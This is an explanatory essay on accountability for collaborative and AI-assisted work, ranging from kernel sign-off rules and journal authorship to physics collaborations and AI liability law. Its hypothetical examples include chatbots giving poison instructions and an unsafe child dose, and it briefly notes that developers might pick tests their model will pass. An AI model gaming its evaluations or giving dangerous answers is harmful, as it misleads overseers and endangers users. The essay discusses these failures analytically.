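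Kernel developers have had to decide what these lines mean when an AI system writes the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify where a contribution came from. The human who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". This is a much broader commitment than the original certificate required. The project's guidelines on generated content add that submitters should understand everything they send in and be prepared to respond to reviewers. An AI assistant that looks for bugs must state what it could not build or test and may never send a report itself.

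Recording the AI's part has been more controversial. The first version of the policy, reported by the Linux news site It's FOSS in April 2026, asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model version. In July the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed leaving out the model names, which in his view gave AI companies free advertising and developers little information. A day later Jeff Layton (2026) proposed dropping the line altogether, because people followed the rule unevenly and nobody was clear what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, disagreed. He suggested getting people to comply and wanted only a signal that someone had used a language model (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). At least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting changes.

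By September 2026 the rule called for just "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). The newest copy of the policy in the kernel's online documentation has no section on this line. The human submitter's duties are the same in every version, and Layton's proposal did not change them, so developers apparently agreed easily on who answers for the code even though they disagreed on whether to record the tool.

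### Why journals bar AI systems from authorship

Kiermer and colleagues surveyed journals and found that every one with a policy on AI authorship ruled it out, for the same reason as ICMJE. Journals that allow AI tools require authors to disclose how they used them.

A language model can often produce an explanation of a faulty analysis, and sometimes a correct new version. But its explanation may not describe what actually happened, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks. The bigger obstacle to holding a model accountable is that nobody can impose consequences on it comparable to those the statistician faces. A journal can refuse to publish the statistician again and a university can dismiss them, which gives them a reason to check the labels. A post on a BMJ blog about medical ethics therefore calls for an "identifiable, sanctionable human" behind every paper,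 no matter how much of it an AI system drafted.

On this reasoning, a model's competence is irrelevant to authorship, so it wouldn't qualify as a fifth author even if it analysed the trial better than any of the four authors could.

AI changes the view that people should answer for their own part. In 1997 a person's part was the work they had done, but someone who submits AI-written code answers for what they have reviewed and approved, which can be far more than they could have written in the same time, or at all. Their approval is meaningful only if they had the time and skill to do the review. When AI systems do a large share of the work, the record should therefore name whoever checked the result and let that person say that they checked only some of it.

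### A record for an AI release

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and wants a record that outsiders could use if something goes wrong. The work has six steps. Ruth selects the training data. Karim designs the rewards, deciding what kind of answer the training should encourage. Wen tests whether the model gives dangerous answers. Daniel searches the training data for test questions that leaked into it, as happened by accident with GPT-4. Ines configures the safeguards, a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. Peter, the head of product, approves the release. "Who could stop it" means the person with authority to halt the release because of a problem at that step.

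| Step | Who did it | Who checked it | Who could stop it | Nearest CRediT role for the person who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Ruth | Daniel | Olga, head of research | Data curation |
| Reward design | Karim | Ruth | Olga, head of research | Methodology |
| Safety evaluation | Wen | An outside testing firm | Olga, head of research | Investigation |
| Contamination check | Daniel | Nobody | Nobody | Validation |
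| Safeguard configuration | Ines | Wen | Peter, head of product | Software |
| Release approval | Peter | Olga | The chief executive | None |

The fourth row should worry anyone who reads the table before the release, because nobody checked Daniel's search and nobody had the authority to act if he found a leak. Daniel was also an awkward choice to do the search, because he had approved the data and a leak would mean that he had missed something.

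A CRediT statement for the same release would supply most of the first column, such as Ruth under data curation and Karim under methodology, though no CRediT role covers Peter's approval of the release. It would supply only part of the second column. Daniel, Ruth and Wen could all appear under validation, but CRediT doesn't specify which step each of them validated, so a reader couldn't tell that one step had no check. The third column would be missing, because supervision and project administration are about running a project, and someone can do either without the power to stop a release.

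The third column matters most when somebody did their job and was overruled. Say Wen finds in testing that the chatbot gives dangerous advice and reports it, but Olga lets the release go ahead anyway. If the record shows only who did what, Wen is listed for safety evaluation, and outsiders will direct their questions to her. With the third column, they would start with Olga. OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4 is unusually detailed about tasks, but it has no equivalent of the third column.

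Adding two more columns would be a modest experiment, within what the supporters of contribution records had in mind. McNutt and colleagues concede that CRediT cannot record exactly what each author did, down to single figures, models or datasets, and they suggest a free web-based tool that authors and publishers could use to experiment with fuller records.

### Failures between the parts

The main objection is that a system can fail even when everyone does their own part properly. Suppose Wen tested the chatbot only in English because she believed the filter would catch dangerous requests in all other languages. Ines configured the filter only for English because she believed Wen's tests had shown the model was safe in the others. Wen then confirmed that the filter worked as specified. After the release, someone asks in Polish how to make a poison, and the chatbot explains it.

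The record doesn't identify who should answer for this. It has a row for the tests and a row for the filter, and both Wen and Ines can show that they delivered what the company had asked for. But neither row includes checking whether the tests and the filter together covered every language. It is also hard to blame Wen and Ines for not talking to each other, because that wasn't part of either job.

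In ordinary research teams, overlapping work prevents some of these failures. Bianchini and Coroama point out that people often stay involved in a neighbouring task only because they know something the people doing it need, such as why the team chose a particular variable. They expect language models to take over some of this by documenting code and summarising decisions, so that teams can divide tasks more cleanly. That may save a lot of time, but Ines may then read a good summary of Wen's tests that doesn't mention Polish because nobody thought to ask, and the two of them may never have the conversation that would have revealed the misunderstanding.

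Defenders of the view can reply that a connection between two parts is also a part and can have an owner. The company could add a row called "Do the tests and the filter cover the same languages?" and put a name in each column. Kernel developers do something similar. Different areas of the code have different maintainers, and submitters can use a script to find whom to contact, so a change that affects two areas can go to the people in charge of both. This seems a perfectly good answer for connections that are known to be risky, and it takes little work.

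This view is harder to apply to connections that nobody has thought about. Six steps can be paired in 15 ways and sixty steps in 1,770, not counting problems that arise only when three steps go wrong together. Most pairs are harmless and don't need an owner, but someone has to decide which ones do. That person's responsibility can't be confined to one row of the table, because the job is to know whether the table is complete. McNutt and colleagues address this by making every author help resolve questions about the whole paper, and Kiermer and colleagues by asking for at least one person who is responsible for all of it. If the company has no such person, someone harmed by the Polish answer will find two employees in the record who did what they were told, and will probably take the complaint to the company instead.

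## The view that the organisation should answer as one body

On this view, the complaint should go to the company. It sold the chatbot, so it should explain why the chatbot gave out a recipe for poison in Polish, fix the fault and compensate anyone harmed. The company should also work out whether the gap was in Wen's tests or Ines's filter. Similarly, drivers whose brakes fail can complain to the manufacturer without first finding out which engineer designed the brakes.

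Scientists and AI developers already sometimes sign work as one body. Hosseini, Holcombe and colleagues (2024) use the term group authorship for bylines that carry the name of a team, project or company, and report that it is becoming more common. Apple's report on its models is an example. One attraction of group authorship is that it reduces disputes among members over whom to list and in what order. But a company's name on a report doesn't show that the company can answer for the work in a way that its staff cannot. The argument that it can do so starts from a problem in government.

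### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute to a government policy in many ways, so when it fails, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This is the many hands problem, and Thompson (1980) considered two common responses to it. One makes the official at the top answer for everything that happens below, and the other makes the whole organisation answer. Thompson rejected both because they distort what responsibility means, and defended personal responsibility instead. This depends on whether an official's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether the official acted freely and knew enough. Officials can offer excuses on both counts, and some of these excuses are good.

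Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in a 1996 essay. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she wrote with three co-authors, returns to it and sets out four levels at which it arises. First, nobody in a software company makes all the development decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, often using code from outside. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the hardware can fail as well as the software, and it may be hard to tell which did.

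Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* uses the example of the radiation therapy machine of that name, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine had two serious software errors, a faulty microswitch and fewer safety features than earlier versions. Each person who worked on it could reasonably think that their own part in the accidents was small.

Thompson's remedy was to scrutinise individuals more closely, but Cooper and colleagues would hold the producer strictly liable for a range of harms that many people contribute to. Under strict liability, a company must compensate victims even if nobody can show that it did anything wrong. Without such a rule, a failure that nobody can trace is treated as bad luck, and the victim bears the cost. Strict liability moves that cost to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which gives them a reason to take more care.

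Under strict liability, a company also could not avoid paying by making the familiar excuses. Nissenbaum complained in her essay that software companies treated bugs as inevitable, blamed the computer, and claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them in the licence.

### What remains after individuals have answered

Suppose investigators follow Thompson's advice and question everyone who worked on the chatbot. They find that Wen could have asked Ines which languages the filter covered, that Ines could have asked Wen, and that their managers could have arranged a meeting. These faults are small, and even together they don't seem as serious as a poisoning. On the organisational view, the company bears the remaining responsibility, because it divided the work so that nobody checked the two parts together, and it had the money and authority to organise the work differently.

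Someone who believes only in individual responsibility can reply that the remainder comes from describing the outcome too broadly. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, develops this reply at length. Investigators of an oil spill may find nobody who caused the environmental damage but several people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Executives can't plead ignorance just because they didn't foresee which crew would cut which corner, since competent executives expect some corner-cutting and guard against it. Similarly, "Who caused the poisoning?" may have no answer, but "Who decided to sell the chatbot in Poland after testing it in English?" probably does.

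This reduces the remainder, but Thompson accepts that it does not eliminate it. An organisation's structure often results from many decisions over many years, and the people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it.

Thompson accepts holding organisations responsible, and would allow legal and financial penalties, but objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible. Then either all its members are equally to blame or none of them are, whatever each of them did. Individuals also still face the consequences, because employees will bear part of any penalty and some will have to carry out the repairs. Thompson would therefore have investigators separate individual errors from structural defects, and then have specific people oversee the structure in future.

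### How particle physicists publish as one body

ATLAS and CMS have used collective authorship for decades. They grant authorship for membership and service to the experiment. Newcomers to ATLAS qualify over about a year, partly by doing a technical job the experiment needs, such as calibrating a piece of the detector or maintaining software. CMS also expects its authors to share the upkeep. Once members of either collaboration qualify, their names go on its papers, including many they did not work on. Most of them would not qualify for authorship of those papers under ICMJE's rules.

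ATLAS and CMS put the collaboration's name at the top of each paper. ATLAS then lists its members alphabetically by surname, so other physicists often cite its papers as "Aad et al.", after Georges Aad, whose name comes early in the alphabet. CMS groups its members by country and institution and lists them alphabetically within each institution, so neither order shows who did the most work.

The teams see no fair way to split the credit because measuring the Higgs boson depends on the people who built the magnets, those who wrote the software that selects within a fraction of a second which collisions to keep, and those who worked night shifts in the control room.

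The collaboration can answer for a paper because it reviews the work internally. A small group does the analysis and describes it in an internal note, usually in much more detail than in the published paper. Members who did not do the analysis then question it, often for months. The draft goes to the whole collaboration for comments before the leadership submits it to a journal. If an outsider later finds an error, the collaboration has records of the analysis and several people besides the original analysts who understand it.

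Physicists still need individual credit, since a university can't use publication lists to choose between two candidates with the same thousand papers. *When Authorship Isn't Enough*, an interview study of high-energy physicists, looks at how they combine formal authorship with informal credit. Internal notes list the people who did an analysis, the collaboration chooses who presents results at conferences, and senior colleagues write references that describe what a candidate did. Insiders can read these signals quite well, but a hiring committee from another field would struggle to, as would a member of the public who wants to know who made a mistake.

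The physics collaborations differ from AI companies in two ways. ATLAS and CMS are separate experiments that look for the same particles with different detectors, so each is a check on the other. No rival rebuilds a company's chatbot to see whether it behaves the same way. The collaborations also have little to sell and rarely hurt anyone by being wrong. Their record is good evidence that a very large group can explain and correct its work, but it is little evidence of whether a group will pay for damage when doing so is expensive.

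### Can anyone vouch for the whole?

ATLAS members share a detector and a set of procedures, but collaborators on many large medical studies share much less. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research*, the philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla (2014) argue that in such research there may be nobody who can answer for the whole, and that the group may be no more able to do so than its members.

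Their argument depends on the fact that researchers can't determine from data alone how much evidence is enough. Researchers will report effects that don't exist if they accept weak evidence and miss real ones if they demand very strong evidence. Which error is worse depends on what they care about.

Imagine that the blood-pressure trial ran in fifty hospitals. One hospital has just been through a scandal about side effects, so its staff record every dizzy spell. Staff at another expect the drug to help their patients a great deal, and record a dizzy spell only if the patient falls. Both practices are defensible, but the combined data follow no single standard, and the people running the trial may not know this. If a patient asks how the trial defined a side effect, nobody can say exactly, because the definition varied between hospitals in ways that nobody fully knows.

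Freedman (2015), in *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief*, quotes the conclusion that perhaps nobody can promise that a "coherent justificatory story" exists, meaning a consistent account of why the researchers designed and ran the study as they did. Freedman also recalls Kukla's earlier look at a 2011 issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its five research articles had between 6 and 27 authors each, most of whom wrote on behalf of larger groups, and the appendices listed hundreds more collaborators.

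This challenges the organisational view more seriously than the many hands problem does, because in that problem the group might still have an answer that no single member has. In the fifty-hospital trial, a group name on the paper gives the patient an address to write to, but whoever opens the letter can't answer it.

Freedman grants that groups have this problem but denies that it makes readers' trust unjustified. A doctor can be justified in trusting the trial if she has enough evidence given what is at stake for her, even if some hospital was careless without her knowing. That may well be true, but having good reason to trust the trial doesn't help her find someone to explain why the drug made her patient dizzy.

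Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, draws a more useful distinction between producing knowledge and possessing it. It may take a group to produce a result, yet an individual expert can know it without relying solely on a colleague's word. If so, a person could vouch for work that they could not have done alone. This fits ATLAS, where reviewers can study an analysis in detail. It helps less with the fifty hospitals, because even an expert cannot recover a rule about dizzy spells that nobody wrote down.

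Philosophers also disagree about whether a group can be responsible at all. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, notes that several of them, including Huebner, refuse to treat groups as agents in their own right because they think groups can't be held responsible in themselves. Palermos points out that, conversely, if a research team can be responsible in itself, that is a reason to treat it as an agent.

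The Brains Blog's *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* discusses an objection by Brad Wray. When malpractice in a team comes to light, the blame nearly always goes to a single researcher, which suggests that credit for the team's knowledge belongs to individuals too. Duncan Pritchard replies that such cases are no problem for the idea of group knowledge. Malpractice is in any case an unrepresentative example, because a person who invents data knows what they are doing, whereas everyone in the fifty hospitals acted in good faith. The dispute matters less for companies, since a court can order a company to pay without deciding whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense.

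Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla don't conclude that accountability is hopeless. They want collaborations to have a social model, which describes how the people in a project work together, what interests they have and how those interests could affect the results. It would describe the collaboration as a model of an experiment describes the apparatus. For the trial, this might mean agreeing, before the first patient arrives, on who decides what counts as a side effect, and recording which hospitals have a stake in the result.

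According to the BSPS summary, *Against Authorship* groups particle physics with multi-site trials as research that has no unified perspective from which anyone can justify its claims. That seems too pessimistic about ATLAS. Perhaps no member has the whole picture, but the collaboration has common procedures for questioning an analysis and can explain them.

An AI company could do the same, because its managers can impose a common standard on everyone who works for them, though they don't always succeed. OpenAI's instructions to the people who labelled GPT-4's training examples were sometimes too vague, so the labellers set their own standards, much as the hospitals did.

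### When nobody can separate the contributions

In the fifty-hospital trial, an investigator with enough time could visit every hospital and ask. This isn't possible with a trained model, even in principle. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes the many hands behind a model as "folded into a single artifact", whose judgment comes from its training data, people's rankings of its answers, and the written principles that its developer trains it to follow. When the model refuses a request, all three shape the refusal at once, and no one contributor could have produced it.

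In most institutions an important judgment passes through several people, and one may catch another's mistake. But a flaw in the guidelines for ranking answers reaches every copy of the model at once, unless something outside the model catches it. Singhal worries that people will then say the model "went rogue" and stop looking for the humans responsible. The organisational view at least rules out that excuse, because the company answers for the model whatever the model did. But Singhal also wants incident reports to record who decided what, as well as how the model behaved.

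Contributions can also merge while people are still working. Say Karim asks an AI system to suggest rules for rewarding the chatbot's answers, rewrites half of them, and asks the system to criticise the result. After a few rounds, nobody can say whose idea a particular rule was. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, thinks this matters less than whether somebody will stand behind the rule. A complete log might show that the AI system proposed it, but not whether Karim understood and accepted it. Ye uses the term "unowned judgment" for a judgment that nobody is prepared to defend, and gives the example of a peer reviewer who submits a chatbot's objections to a paper without being able to explain them.

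Ye allows either a person or an institution to own a judgment, which seems to favour the organisational view. The company can adopt Karim's rules as its own and promise to correct them. But Ye also expects an owner to be able to explain the reasoning, and a company can do that only if someone who works there can. If Karim never understood a rule, the company has taken responsibility for something it can't explain.

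An organisation may not know that its account of its own work is wrong. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI from colleagues because it might look like laziness. A company whose engineers do the same will give outsiders a sincere but wrong account of how it built its product.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame* and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identified 20 conditions that have this effect. In one, responsibility is spread across roles and teams within an organisation, and in another, it is spread across several organisations. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

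Nguyen and colleagues' count of 17 out of 20 is weaker evidence against the organisational view than it seems. They record each condition only as detected or not, so the count doesn't measure how severe the problem is. They also chose a case that suits their argument, because OpenClaw has no single organisation to hold responsible. It brings together the framework's developers, companies that supply models, plug-in developers and individuals who run agents, under a licence that disclaims liability, and an agent's operator may be anonymous.

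Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can return if the arrangement changes, and a law that makes one company answer for a product is such a change. The law deals directly with the spread of responsibility inside the company, because outsiders no longer have to find the employee responsible. It does less about two other conditions on the list: the market power that shields some companies from the rules and the pressure to put profit before accountability.

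### What the law already requires of companies

Legislators have mostly put the duties on organisations. The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on the "provider", normally the company that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and a regulator can enforce these duties without knowing who did which part of the work.

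The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. But an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

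California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. The state can penalise a company that breaks these rules. But as Singhal notes, the law creates no new liability for harm, so someone injured by a chatbot can't use it to claim compensation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

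The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is closer to what Cooper and colleagues have in mind. It treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. The Polish user's family could therefore bring a claim without knowing about Wen or Ines.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main duties | Applies from | What the company may have to pay |
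|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider | Document the model; for the most capable ones, also test, reduce risks and report incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider, with some duties for businesses that use the system | Manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible | December 2027 or August 2028 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
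| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations |
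| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, including the provider of an AI system | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for the harm |

### When several companies build one system

It is fairly easy to say who answers for a chatbot when one company has built all of it, but often several companies are involved. Suppose Company A trains a general-purpose base model. Company B fine-tunes it for pharmacies by training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples. Company C, a pharmacy chain, adds the result to its website.

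Company A has trained the model to ask for a child's weight before it suggests a dose. Company B's examples, which are short answers that pharmacists wrote for each other, weaken this habit. Company C knows that the model sometimes fails to ask, but assumes that parents will mention the weight themselves. But its website passes on only the first 200 characters of each message. A father types a long question with his daughter's weight at the end, and the chatbot recommends an adult dose. Each company tested its own part and found nothing wrong with it, and unlike Wen and Ines, the people responsible for the parts had no common employer.

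Reed, Austria and colleagues explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) why the last company in such a chain often can't see the danger. Its suppliers may keep what they know secret for commercial reasons, or may not know that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way the parts interact, and appear only when customers start using the system. Company A knows most about the model and least about the pharmacies, while the reverse is true of Company C.

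It would therefore be unfair to make any one of these companies answer for everything, since much of it is outside that company's knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated business that uses the AI system, here the pharmacy chain, but give its suppliers duties too. Each supplier's duties would depend on its contribution, what it knows and controls, and what it could have prevented.

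Cooper and colleagues add that the maker of a base model may share the blame for a bad use if it doesn't say clearly what the model is suitable for. They also point out that the base model is itself the work of many hands, so the problem occurs within companies as well as between them. Still, they regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge.

EU law already divides some of the duties between the two companies. Company A must give Company B documentation about the model's abilities and limits. If Company B sells the pharmacy chatbot under its own name, it becomes the chatbot's provider. It doesn't normally become the provider of the underlying model, because the Commission's guidelines apply that label only to companies whose changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

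Under the Product Liability Directive, if two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the girl's family can claim the full amount from any one of them without working out each company's share. The companies then settle the division among themselves. For compensation, the law treats the liable companies almost as one body, but it doesn't do this for explanations and repairs. If Company C pays the family, it still can't retrain Company A's model, and Company A may refuse to say how the model works.

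There may also be no company to pay compensation. The directive exempts free open-source software developed outside a business, so someone harmed by a project like OpenClaw might have a claim only against whoever ran the agent.

### Paying without changing

When a company exists, it is often better placed to put things right than any of its employees. Hardly any engineer could afford to compensate a family for a poisoning. A company can also withdraw the chatbot, retrain it and test it in Polish, even after the people who built it have left. DeepSeek, for example, can still repair V4 although the people marked with asterisks have left the company.

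A penalty doesn't always give a company a good reason to be careful, though. Suppose skipping a safety step would let a company release a model early and earn $20 million, and the worst it expects is a single $1 million fine under SB 53. Even if the fine were certain, the company would come out $19 million ahead. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that fine would be 0.01% of revenue. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be $300 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense.

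This arithmetic leaves out damage to a company's reputation and doesn't prove that any AI developer thinks this way, but there is some testimony that a few do. One researcher told Nguyen and colleagues in an interview that start-ups don't really care about accountability, because they know that market attention goes mostly to large companies and that their own failures are hard to notice.

One advantage of compensation over a fixed fine is that a company that does more harm has to pay more. But victims have to realise that the chatbot caused the harm and be able to prove it. And if the company goes bankrupt, they bear any losses it can't pay for.

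A company can also pay compensation without answering for what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that attention to who must pay can crowd out other parts of responsibility, including this duty to answer. A company might settle with the family on condition that nobody discusses the case. Outsiders then wouldn't learn that the tests and the filter covered only English, and other companies could make the same mistake.

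In Thompson's view, the commission on the September 11 attacks weakened its recommendations by not identifying the individuals responsible. It said that it did not aim to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. The commission found that "information was not shared" but did not say who should have shared it, so someone who wanted to redesign the jobs involved would not have known which ones to change.

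A chatbot company could similarly announce that its testing did not cover all languages. This would be true, and Peter, who approved the release, could go on to approve the next one. Meanwhile, the fine would reduce the shareholders' profits and perhaps everyone's bonus, including Wen's and Ines's.

Defenders of the organisational view may reply that the company can hold its own inquiry and discipline whomever it likes. ATLAS doesn't tell the public who did each analysis, but it records the names in internal notes, so its members can find the right person when something goes wrong. An AI company can keep similar records. But Olga and the chief executive would probably run the inquiry. Olga checked Peter's decision and the chief executive could have stopped it, so neither has much reason to ask why they let it go ahead.

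## The view that a named officer should answer for the whole

Outsiders would have less reason to distrust an inquiry run by Olga and the chief executive if the company had announced, before the chatbot went on sale, that Peter would answer for its release. Supporters of a named officer think the person with the authority to approve or stop a release should be accountable for it, however little of the work they did. Peter didn't train or test the chatbot, but he could have asked Wen and Ines which languages they had covered, and held it back until somebody tested it in Polish. He would also answer for anything missing from the table of steps, which would give him a reason to look for gaps before approving the release.

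Under the more careful versions of the view, the officer must always explain a failure and make sure somebody corrects it, but is punished only for misusing their authority. This meets Thompson's objection to blaming the official at the top for everything.

### The guarantor in medical journals

In 1997, Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed lists of contributors and also guarantors, people who had contributed substantially and had made an extra effort to protect the integrity of the whole project by organising, overseeing and double-checking the work. Contributor lists never replaced authorship, as Marušić observes almost thirty years later in *Forward to the Past*, but some journals did adopt the guarantor.

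The BMJ requires every research paper to have a guarantor, who accepts full responsibility for the work and the conduct of the study, had access to the data, and controlled the decision to publish. JAMA requires only that at least one author confirm having had full access to the data and take responsibility for their integrity and for the accuracy of the analysis. The journals of the American Diabetes Association print the guarantor's name with a similar promise.

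In the drug trial, the clinician would be the natural guarantor. ICMJE's rules already require all four authors to help once someone has found the swapped labels. A guarantor's duty begins earlier, so the clinician might have asked a second statistician to rerun the code before the paper went to the journal.

Journals let authors choose their guarantor, and an editor can't easily tell whether that person double-checked anything. A team might choose its head of department because the name looks reassuring. A head who only read the final draft shouldn't qualify under the BMJ's conditions, but could still sign the statement. Surveys of honorary authorship seldom cover how teams choose guarantors, so it is hard to say how common honorary guarantors are.

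### Two physicists who resigned over a faulty cable

Particle physicists have no guarantors, but their collaborations have leaders, and two leaders of the OPERA collaboration lost their posts in 2012 after a famous mistake. OPERA, an experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in central Italy, measured neutrinos, very light particles, sent from CERN about 730 kilometres away. In September 2011 the team announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, which should be impossible under Einstein's theory of relativity.

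The members had disagreed about whether to publish, and Physics World reported that the discussions became so animated that the collaboration held a vote. Some members wanted an independent check of one step in the analysis. The team couldn't time a single neutrino from start to finish, so it compared the shape of each bunch of protons at CERN with the pattern of arrivals in Italy to work out the delay. Luca Stanco, who led the group from Padua, considered the result too preliminary and, like several colleagues, kept his name off the first draft of the paper.

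CERN then sent much shorter bunches, which made that step unnecessary, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. A badly connected optical fibre was delaying the time signal to OPERA's clock by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran behind and recorded every arrival too early. Strassler (2012) explains that a second timing fault made some arrivals look later than they were, which reduced the total error to about the 60 nanoseconds the team had announced. OPERA worked this out itself, partly by comparing its timing with that of a neighbouring detector, LVD.

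The collaboration disclosed two possible errors on 22 February 2012, according to Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*. In late March its board, made up of representatives of the member institutions, voted on its confidence in the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. Gizmodo's *Two leaders of faster than light neutrino team resign*, citing Science, reported that 16 of the 29 group leaders voted against them, which matches the 55% Stanco gave Physics World. The vote fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to remove them, but both resigned. Autiero said they were worried about a "large split" in the team, according to Talking Points Memo's *Scientists Resign After Faster-Than-Light Particle Results Questioned*.

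The case shows that leaders can bear consequences for a mistake they didn't personally make, and that a group can carry on after they go. It is less clear what Ereditato and Autiero were answering for. Some members objected to how they had handled the affair, and Stanco had objected to announcing the result. Others thought announcing it was the best way to let other groups test it. The leaders had also shared authority over publication by letting members vote, yet those who voted in favour kept their places. Under the BMJ's rule, a guarantor controls the decision to publish, and it is hard to say that anyone at OPERA had sole control.

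The resignations did not help anyone understand the error either. The people who investigated the cable explained it, and they had done much of that work before the vote. A named officer can make sure an explanation appears, but will often have to get it from somebody else.

### Executives who certify the accounts

Lawmakers have tried to define more precisely what a leader answers for. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed following huge accounting frauds. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report.

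In the certificate, both officers state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the figures fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to detect errors and fraud, and report what they concluded when they evaluated them. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in those controls and any fraud by managers.

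An officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if the certification is wilful. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, the regulator can also reclaim a year's worth of the two officers' bonuses and share-sale profits, even if someone else committed the misconduct.

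The part about controls is the most useful for AI. A chief executive may not have known about one false invoice, but has signed a statement accepting responsibility for the system that should have caught it. In an equivalent certificate for the chatbot, Peter would confirm that the company had a procedure for finding gaps between the tests and the filter, and that he had checked whether it worked.

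Proving what an officer knew is still difficult. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, under the new Act over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five people who had served as its chief financial officer pleaded guilty. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

The evidence on the Act's effects is encouraging but hard to interpret. Audit Analytics, a firm that tracks company filings, counted more than 1,800 corrections of published accounts in 2006 and fewer than 500 in 2019. The certificates can't explain all of this fall, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and made large companies pay for an outside audit of their controls. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, also found that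 managers manipulated the bookkeeping less after the Act but did more to flatter profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. If an officer had to certify test results, AI developers might similarly choose tests that the model was likely to pass.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's regime for senior managers came from frustration with bankers' excuses after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that executives had avoided punishment by not looking too closely at what their staff were doing. Those who couldn't claim ignorance said that everyone had taken part in the decision, an excuse the commission called the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence.

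The Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Before someone takes a senior post, the firm must get a regulator's approval and submit a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will answer for. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map showing how the statements fit together, so that the regulator can spot any activity that nobody is in charge of. If two people share a post, each normally answers for all of it.

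When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for the activity. It can penalise that manager only if it shows that they failed to take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this before the regime began.

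Suppose a similar regime applied to the chatbot, and Peter's statement gave him responsibility for the release. He would probably be safe if he had asked Wen and Ines which languages they had covered and one of them had wrongly said all of them, but probably not if he had approved the release based on a slide that read "testing complete".

The case of the British bank TSB came close to this. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and up to 1.9 million people had trouble getting at their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. Abarca hadn't built the platform, but the PRA found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance from its main supplier that it was ready to run the platform.

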